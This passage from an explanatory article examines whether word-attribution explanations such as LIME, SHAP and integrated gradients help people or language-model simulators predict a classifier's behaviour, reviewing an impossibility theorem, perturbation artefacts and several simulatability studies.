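Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME failed to identify words that were necessary for the output, but a similar explanation can arise when no single word is necessary. Suppose any one of six words in a review is enough for a positive output, so only replacing all six would flip it. Most random copies of the review keep at least one of the words, so the output is nearly always positive. An equally weighted fit over all 64 combinations of kept and replaced words gives each word a slope of 0.03, with an intercept of 0.89, much like the real explanation. If the classifier instead needed all six words at once, the slopes would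 be the same but the intercept would be about −0.08.

The new words may also have made the output negative. "Devoid" sounds like evidence against a film, and LIME could not score a word that wasn't in the original. The Decision Boundary explanation showed a different edit that also made the output negative: "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events." This version has no "devoid", but like the other edit it replaces "bittersweet" and "rich". Running the classifier on the review with those two words deleted and not replaced would help show whether the output changed because the review lost positive evidence or because it gained negative evidence.

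The anchor for this review was the single word "bittersweet", so it did not apply to reviews without that word. A student who took it to mean that a review without "bittersweet" must be negative would have been right about the edited version, but by faulty reasoning. Hase and Bansal want better methods for separating necessary factors from sufficient ones and for showing which features of an explained text matter for a new one.

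### A proof that some scores can do no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the trouble is general for a family of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. Their theorem covers any method whose scores meet two conditions:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over a chosen set of baseline inputs.
- *Linearity*: if a model is a sum of smaller models that each use one feature, every feature gets the score it would get in its own small model.

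For a model of that kind, f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d), the two conditions fix the scores completely:

φⱼ = gⱼ(xⱼ) − average of gⱼ over the baselines

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an explanation as a hypothesis test. Suppose a reader wants to know whether slightly increasing one feature would raise or lower the output. The reader may use any rule for turning the scores into an answer, including one that involves tossing a coin. The rule's *sensitivity* is its lowest probability of answering "raise" for any model where that is true, and its *specificity* is its lowest probability of answering "lower" for any model where that is true. The theorem states that

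sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

No rule based on the scores can guarantee a total above 1, and a person can reach 1 without the scores by tossing a fair coin (0.5 + 0.5) or always answering "raise" (1 + 0).

The theorem assumes *richness*, meaning that the range of possible models includes functions that follow one pattern near the input and a different pattern further away. Neural networks easily meet this assumption. If the reader knew the model was linear, the theorem would not apply, because the slope would be the same everywhere.

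The proof uses this freedom to build two models that share their scores but behave in opposite ways. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose a model that adds up one function per feature, and make the output rise with the feature of interest near the input.
2. Leave that function alone near the input, but change it further away. This moves its average over the baselines, so the feature's score can take any value at all.
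3. Build another model whose output falls near the input, and adjust it in the same way until every score matches.
4. Give the scores to the reader. They are identical for both models, so the reader answers "raise" with the same probability q each time. The sensitivity is then at most q and the specificity at most 1 − q, and these add up to 1.

A classifier that looks only at the number of exclamation marks in a review makes this concrete. The review has two, and the baseline is a review with none:

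| Exclamation marks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of positive, rising model | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Probability of positive, falling model | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

With only one feature, completeness alone determines the score, which is 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 for both models. (Integrated gradients needs a smooth curve through the four points, but its score depends only on the two endpoints.) Adding a third exclamation mark raises the probability to 0.8 in one model and lowers it to 0.3 in the other. The +0.3 correctly describes how the review differs from the baseline, but it doesn't help predict the effect of another exclamation mark.

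### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem doesn't cover LIME, whose scores need not be complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues treat it separately. For model A, LIME's weighted sum for the full review is 0.75, but the model outputs 1. LIME can still run into the same difficulty, as the identical slopes for "warm" and "clever" show.

Sensitivity and specificity are also worst cases over every model in the class. A trained classifier may behave much more predictably than a pair of functions designed to mislead a reader, so the scores could still be a decent guide most of the time. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't give the error rate for a typical sentiment classifier.

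For highlighted words, the most important limit is the assumption that features are continuous, or discrete with more than a few possible values. The exclamation-mark example needs at least three values: the review's own, the baseline and one other. A word that can only be present or absent has no third value. If a model used only that word, the word's score would be the output with the word minus the output without it, which is exactly the effect of deleting it. For present-or-absent words, the problem comes from combinations, as in models A and B, and the relevant result is the lower bound of You and colleagues.

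Integrated gradients on text is a mixed case because it works on embeddings, whose values are continuous. The theorem can apply, but to questions about small changes to those values. The closest question a reader might ask is what happens if a word is replaced by one with a very similar embedding.

### Querying the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. They analysed attribution methods in theory and tested them on eight datasets, and they conclude that this direct approach can outperform many more complicated methods once the question is precise. Its drawback is the computing time, which they put at about 20,000 evaluations of the model, four times the number of copies that LIME makes by default.

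Some questions about words take far fewer runs to answer. Deleting each word of a 20-word review in turn takes 20 runs, and deleting every pair takes another 190. Those 210 runs would reveal the difference between models A and B, because deleting "warm" alone changes model A's output, while model B's output changes only when both words are deleted. The runs could still miss dependence on larger groups of words, and testing every combination of the 20 words would take more than a million runs.

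Repeated queries can also show how a model behaves across many texts. For example, an auditor could measure how often replacing "husband" with "friend" changes a classifier's verdict on hotel reviews. Testing 1,000 randomly chosen reviews that contain "husband" would give a percentage accurate to within about three percentage points, 19 times out of 20. A percentage also needs less interpretation than a colour highlight.

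People who can run the model on the next review don't need to predict its output. When they can't, earlier queries help them predict it only if the results form a pattern they can remember and apply. Arora and colleagues' participants still predicted poorly after hundreds of queries of their own choosing. A program that chose the queries and summarised the results might help more.

### Words that never got a score

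LIME's copies contain only words from the original text, so an explanation of one review contains no information about most of the next review's vocabulary.

Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test created this problem by design, because their program edited reviews by swapping nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and prepositions for words with similar embeddings. Such words tend to appear in similar contexts but can differ in meaning, which may be how "human events" became "devoid events". The students had LIME scores for some of the removed words but none for their replacements.

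One test item shows how much can depend on a single unscored word. The original review called a film "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys", and the classifier's output was negative. LIME's intercept was 0.54 and its five weights summed to −0.13, for a total of 0.41. The largest weight was −0.18 for "cynical". In the edited version, "cynical" became "crass" and "serious" became "deliberate". A student who understood every number in the explanation would still have to guess the weight of "crass". If it counts as heavily as "cynical" did, the total stays at 0.41 and the output should remain negative, but if it counts for nothing, the total rises to 0.59 and the output should turn positive.

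People can fill some gaps in an explanation with their general knowledge of English. Most would expect "crass" to count against a film, and a good classifier will often treat it that way. But they could have guessed this without an explanation, and such guesses are least reliable where the classifier has learned something odd.

The published version of Anchors puts words from outside a text into its copies of that text. But the resulting rule still mentions only words in the original, so it doesn't show how an unfamiliar word would affect the prediction in a review the rule doesn't cover.

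### Scores calculated from broken sentences

Even the words LIME has scored may have different effects in a real sentence, because LIME measures their effects in fragments of text, and a classifier may respond erratically to these. When it does, LIME's scores describe those responses accurately but are a poor guide to the next real text. This would be a problem even if LIME gave the same scores on every run.

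Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, measured how badly BERT classifiers cope with such fragments. They used three tasks: the sentiment of film-review sentences, whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points:

| Task | Accuracy on full text | Fall after deleting one word | Fall on LIME's copies |
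|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 87.8% | 3.5 | 16.4 |
| Pairs of sentences | 90.9% | 4.9 | 25.7 |
| Questions about passages | 69.1% | 1.1 | 17.9 |

Some of this drop in accuracy is due to missing evidence rather than strange grammar, and people would also make more mistakes with half a review than with a whole one. Still, LIME's scores depend largely on texts where the classifier is much less accurate than usual, whereas deleting a single word at a time barely affects its accuracy.

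Pham and colleagues then tried to repair LIME by making its copies more natural. Their version, LIME-BERT, fills each gap with the word that BERT, used here as a language model, considers most likely. To compare it with ordinary LIME, they removed each method's highest-scoring words from the film-review data, trained five new classifiers on what was left and tested them on sentences with their top words removed in the same way. If a method has found the informative words, the new classifiers should do badly. With nothing removed, they were right 92.6% of the time. (This test also included single phrases, which are easier than full sentences.)

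| Words removed | Chosen at random | Chosen by LIME | Chosen by LIME-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.2% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| 20% | 87.8% | 75.3% | 72.2% |
| 30% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 70.8% |

LIME-BERT did better than LIME at all three levels, by 1.5 to 6.6 points. It also did better in two variants of the test that replaced the top words instead of deleting them, although one of the differences was negligible. But Pham and colleagues found no improvement when they compared the highlights with words people marked as important. On a combined measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, LIME scored 0.568 and LIME-BERT 0.557.

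These results suggest that natural copies are worthwhile, but they are only indirect evidence about whether people can predict a model's behaviour. The retrained classifiers are new models, so the test shows which words carry information about sentiment, but the original classifier may have relied on other words. Agreement with people's choices measures how plausible an explanation seems, not how faithful it is to the model.

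Replacing a word can also mislead, because the replacement may be the original word. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 as the missing word in "___ air balloons", so the "changed" copy is identical to the original. Pham and colleagues studied a method that replaces one word at a time in this way and found that it gives such words a score near zero however much the classifier depends on them. The scores stayed near zero even after they scrambled the classifier's final layer. In film-review sentences, BERT's first choice was the original word about 49% of the time. Across all three tasks, they found no evidence that this kind of replacement works better than deleting the word.

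Balkır and colleagues had a similar problem in early trials, when BERT kept producing the same few common words. They instead trained a language model to fill gaps with phrases of one to seven tokens, using only text labelled as neutral. This makes the model less likely to put back the hateful content whose effect they want to measure. Users can also read the altered sentences and judge whether they are reasonable, which is hard to do with fragments.

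A score also means something different depending on whether the word was deleted or replaced. Deleting "bittersweet" measures the effect of losing the word, while replacing it with "teary" measures the effect of that particular swap. Someone predicting the output for an edited review needs to know the effect of the swap, which can be large even when deleting the word has almost no effect.

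## Do word attributions help language models predict other models?

Word attributions have given language models little or no help in predicting other models. Quoted sentences and step-by-step reasoning have helped much more, but much of their benefit seems to come from information about the task rather than about the model that produced them.

Researchers use language models instead of human readers mainly because people are slow and expensive. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) compared a language model's predictions with people's, and needed ten people working 40 hours each to cover 1,848 prompts. The cost also limits what experiments can detect. In Hase and Bansal's study with students, the estimate of LIME's effect on text had an interval of almost ten points either way. A program can answer thousands of questions cheaply, and a developer can rerun an automatic test after every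 change to an explanation method, which is impractical with people.

### From trained students to GPT-4

Researchers first replaced human participants with neural networks trained for the task. Pruthi and colleagues, whose crowd workers got no detectable benefit from LIME or attention highlights, also trained *student* models to imitate a classifier. Some students trained only on the classifier's outputs, while others also had highlights during training. No student had highlights during testing, so the highlights could not leak the classifier's output. Attention highlights helped the students most, and integrated gradients also did well. In 2022, Chen, Johnson and colleagues introduced SimEvals, which trains a program on the information that participants in a planned experiment would see. If the program can't learn to answer the experiment's questions, the information is probably not enough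 for people either.

Mills and colleagues used GPT-4 without special training. Their benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions on 12 topics related to AI safety, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. They avoided questions with a correct answer, because GPT-4 could have predicted a good model's response just by knowing that answer. They wrote the questions from templates with five gaps and kept some of the words and phrases that fill the gaps out of the training questions.

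GPT-4 had to predict a target model's behaviour on test questions. For each test question, it saw the ten most similar training questions and the target model's probability of answering "yes" to each. In the explanation conditions, it also saw an explanation of each of those ten answers, but none for the test question. For attention and integrated gradients, the explanation listed the 25 tokens with the highest scores by absolute value. It did not show whether each token pushed the model toward "yes" or "no".

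The score measures how far GPT-4's predicted probability p̃ is from the target model's actual probability p:

KL = average of [ p · log(p/p̃) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − p̃)) ]

Without explanations, GPT-4 averaged 0.10 for one target model and 0.08 for the other, where zero is a perfect prediction. It again averaged 0.10 and 0.08 with attention, and 0.10 and 0.09 with integrated gradients. So the two methods that had helped trained students did not reliably help GPT-4.

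To check whether GPT-4 could use any explanation at all, Mills and colleagues tested it on an artificial model that adds up five numbers, one for each gap in the template. GPT-4 scored 0.54 without an explanation. The score improved to 0.30 with a rough description of which gaps mattered most and in which direction, and to 0.16 with the exact weights. GPT-4 could evidently use an explanation that described a simple rule covering every question from a template. The lists of tokens each described a single answer, from models that probably don't follow such a simple rule.

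### One word, one sentence or a chain of reasoning

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared word scores with other explanations on the same questions. The three target models, small versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Some questions had no answer in the passage, so the correct response was "NA". For each of 1,204 passages, Hong and Roth drew two questions at random. GPT-5-mini saw the first question and the target model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to the second. This test is looser than counterfactual simulation with edited reviews, because the second question may have little to do with the first.

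GPT-5-mini made each prediction once without an explanation of the first answer and once with one. There were six kinds:

- *Word*: a fixed sentence naming the highest-scoring word. A version of SHAP first scored the sentences of the passage, then the words within the top sentence.
- *Sentence*: a fixed phrase followed by a quotation of the highest-scoring sentence.
- *Sentence and word*: both of these together.
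- *Rewritten*: a fluent paraphrase of the same sentence and word by another language model, GPT-4o-mini.
- *Afterthought*: a short justification that the target model wrote after answering.
- *Chain of thought*: step-by-step reasoning that the target model wrote before answering.

A prediction counted as an exact match if it was the same as the target model's answer, apart from details of formatting. The table shows how much each explanation changed the share of exact matches, in percentage points:

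| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Rewritten | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Afterthought | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

For Llama, naming a single word in the explanation corrected 58 wrong predictions and made 62 right ones wrong. If the pairs of questions are treated as independent, the 95% interval is about 1.8 points either side of each figure in the first row, so a benefit of even three points is unlikely for any of the three models. When the explanation named three words, exact matches were less than two points higher than with no explanation for every model.

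One of Hong and Roth's examples suggests why. Asked who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, the model answered "Arthur Woolf", and the highest-scoring word was "Arthur", which GPT-5-mini had already seen in the answer. In their other example, the answer was "pseudo-sciences" and the highest-scoring word was "pseudo". Such scores may be faithful, but they add nothing that would help predict the answer to another question.

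The gain from whole sentences is harder to interpret. According to the prompts in the paper's appendix, GPT-5-mini never saw the passage, so a quoted sentence gave it part of the text that the target model was reading. That could help with the second question even if the sentence revealed nothing about how the model worked. A random sentence from the passage raised exact matches for Llama by 4.5 points, about a quarter of the gain from the highest-scoring sentence. The highest-scoring sentence added 12 points more than the random one, so the scores did pick out more useful sentences. But that sentence probably contains the answer to the first question, and the second question may often concern the same sentence, since many unanswerable questions are close imitations of answerable ones.

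The rewritten explanations fit this interpretation. They were nearly as long as the quotations, but in the engine example GPT-4o-mini kept the 1805 patent and dropped an 1804 invention mentioned in the same sentence. A paraphrase that keeps only what is relevant to the first question is less likely to help with the second. Giving GPT-5-mini the passage in both conditions would separate knowledge of the text from knowledge of the model.

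Hong and Roth repeated the Llama test with DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor. The gain from sentence attributions fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points, while chain of thought still added 17.9 points and word attributions again made no difference (−0.1). How much sentence attributions help therefore depends heavily on the predictor.

### Borrowed reasoning works almost as well

Chain of thought gave the largest gains, but it also contains facts from the passage. In one example, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and GPT-5-mini first predicted 1890. It correctly changed its prediction to "NA" after reading in the target model's reasoning that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. Anyone who had read the passage could have supplied that fact.

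To find out how much of the benefit is specific to a model, Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. The gains in exact matches, in percentage points, were:

| Model to predict | With its own reasoning | With reasoning from the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 19.0 (Mistral), 22.8 (Qwen) |
| Mistral | 18.4 | 16.3 (Llama), 17.4 (Qwen) |
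| Qwen | 22.3 | 20.1 (Llama), 21.8 (Mistral) |

A model's own reasoning always helped most on this measure, but the difference was small. The average gain was 21.5 points with a model's own reasoning and 19.6 with another model's. On a second measure, which gives credit for partly matching answers, Mistral's reasoning helped predict Qwen slightly more than Qwen's own did.

If the three models resemble one another, some of the shared benefit could be real knowledge of how all three behave. Even so, it would be badly wrong to credit all 21.5 points to insight into one particular model. Hong and Roth did not run this test on the quoted sentences or the single words.

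### Training a model on the explanations

Hong and Roth also trained students, much as Pruthi and colleagues had. Each student was a small version of Qwen that learned to copy a target model's answers, and some students also learned to write the explanation. The training minimised

L = L(answer) + λ · L(explanation)

where each L measures the student's errors on that part of the text, and λ is zero for the students that learned only from answers. At the test, every student read the passage and the question but had no explanation.

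Learning to write word or sentence explanations changed exact matches by between −1.0 and +0.2 points. Reading sentence explanations had helped GPT-5-mini a lot, so the lack of improvement here fits the idea that the sentences had mainly made up for the missing passage. Learning to write chains of thought improved the match with Llama by 15.3 points and with Mistral by 3.3. Hong and Roth argue that leakage alone is unlikely to explain this, because the students had no explanation to read at the test. But practice at reasoning may have made the students better at answering questions in general, which would also bring their answers closer to those of a target model that is often right.

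Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (March 2026) report much larger gains from attributions in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*. They fed scores for how much each source word contributed to each word of a translation into a student model's attention mechanism. On German-to-English translation, the student's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 25.8 to as much as 45.8.

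But Nourbakhsh and colleagues calculated the main scores from the reference translation and gave them to the student during both training and testing. Each word of the translation has its own column of scores, so the student had information about the translation's length and word order before it started. They call this an "oracle" setting and use the results only to rank attribution methods. The ranking may show which scores carry the most information about the translation, but it is not evidence that word scores help anyone predict a translation the model has yet to produce.

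### Simulators that do the classifier's job instead

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) returned to text classifiers and LIME, using a design similar to Hase and Bansal's forward test. An LLM simulator saw 20 texts and the classifier's outputs, with or without explanations, then predicted the outputs for 20 new texts without explanations. Half of the classifier's outputs were wrong. The texts included film reviews, news articles and short biographies, and Poché and colleagues repeated the procedure with 50 random selections for each set of classes.

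In a comparison of ten attribution methods using one simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B, LIME came first, but its average lead over the others was only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, and none of the differences between methods was significant. Compared with no explanation, LIME produced a small, significant gain with Qwen-3.5-9B, no significant change with Gemma-4-12B or Phi-4, and significantly worse predictions with Llama-3.1-8B.

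Explanations may have had so little effect because the simulators were mostly classifying the texts on their own. When they had seen only the class names, their predictions on long film reviews matched the true sentiment more than 90% of the time but the classifier's output only about half the time, as would be expected if they ignored the classifier.

On several other datasets, the simulators agreed with the classifier on more than 70% of texts without seeing any of its outputs. Since half of the outputs were wrong, a simulator that reaches 70% must match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, even if it matches every correct output. The simulators and the classifier apparently make mistakes on many of the same texts.

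In tests with a different kind of explanation, telling the simulator to copy the classifier even where it disagreed with the classifier generally lowered accuracy. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators did worse on their own. Poché and colleagues say their results don't prove that the simulators ignored the explanations. Their simulators had no more than 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger models might make better use of word scores, but they would also be better at solving the task directly.

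### An explanation that only names the class

Hiding the class names is one way to stop a simulator from classifying texts itself. If the classes are called "Class_0" and "Class_1" instead of "dentist" and "surgeon", the simulator has to infer what each label means from the examples. But an explanation of one of those examples can reveal a label's meaning, which is a new form of leakage.

Poché and colleagues demonstrated the leak with *concept explanations*, which describe patterns in a model's internal calculations using a few typical words. For example, words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth" summed up a genuine concept for the class "dentist". The researchers also added a fake method, *classes-as-concepts*, whose only concept for each class is the class's name. Its explanation for "dentist" is "dentist", which contains no information about how the classifier recognises dentists.

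With the class names visible, the fake method did no better than no explanation, differing by only 0.2 percentage points. With the names hidden, it beat every genuine method, so a researcher who ranked methods by this test would have chosen one that explains nothing. Accuracy with the fake method was 13.8 points higher than with no explanation and 2.2 points higher than with the best genuine concepts.

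Poché and colleagues did not run the hidden-name test on LIME, but its word scores could leak the meaning of a label in the same way. If LIME highlights "dentistry" in a biography labelled "Class_0", the simulator learns what the label means even if the classifier hardly used the word. Removing the class names from explanations would not be enough, since related words give the same clue. Poché and colleagues recommend that every such test include a fake method like theirs as a baseline for genuine methods to beat, along with several simulators and tasks that a simulator can't easily solve from prior knowledge.

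### People gained two points and a lot of confidence

The remaining question is whether a language model's gains predict people's gains. Hong and Roth addressed it in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), though with models' written explanations instead of word scores. The target models answered yes-or-no questions that required general knowledge and reasoning. Given a question and the model's answer, 28 people and two language models predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

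The people predicted only GPT-4's answers, on 50 questions with seven follow-ups each. Their simulation accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. If the two rounds had been separate samples of that size, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 2.6 percentage points, so the two-point gain may not be real. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, a much larger increase than any benefit the explanations can have had.

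The benefit also depended on the follow-up question. Accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.82 when the follow-up added relevant facts, but fell from 0.56 to 0.54 when GPT-3.5 had written it. Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the follow-up, such as the existence of a free school lunch programme. Explanations could mislead when they contained a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One participant read a comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

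The two language models seemed to benefit far more. Averaged over the target models and types of follow-up, explanations raised the weaker one's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15. But these models could decline to guess, and without explanations the weaker one's accuracy was only 0.405 on one set of questions, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Part of its gain probably came from guessing more often. Chain of thought was no better than justifications written afterwards, the opposite of Hong and Roth's result in June, so even the ranking of explanations can change with the task.

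Hong and Roth compared the language model's individual yes-or-no predictions with people's on the same questions. The model agreed with the person 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time. A language model that agrees with people this rarely can't show which explanations will help them, or on which questions.

### Information that is present but unused

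A gain in an automatic test shows that an explanation contains information that one particular predictor can use. Further controls are needed to show that the information is about the target model. One such control, used by Hong and Roth, is to swap in another model's explanation, which would be easy to add to any test of word scores. If highlights from a different classifier help just as much, the simulator is probably learning about the texts rather than the target model.

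When explanations don't improve predictions, the predictor may be at fault. The artificial model in ALMANACS is a useful check because it tests whether GPT-4 can apply a helpful explanation when given one. If a predictor passes such a check, a null result is better evidence that the explanations lack usable information, at least in the form the predictor was given.

Neither kind of result establishes how well people will predict a model. An LLM simulator has every example in its context while it predicts, whereas Hase and Bansal's students had trouble remembering 16 examples. People also predicted Arora and colleagues' linear classifier poorly after seeing its exact word weights, even though a short program could calculate every output from those weights.

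Mills and colleagues gave people and GPT-4 the same prompts, and overall no explanation clearly beat the control for either. On questions about hiring decisions, however, highlighted words helped people but not GPT-4, which was already predicting well without them. A test on a language model can therefore help researchers decide which explanations to try on people first, but they can't safely use it to rule one out.
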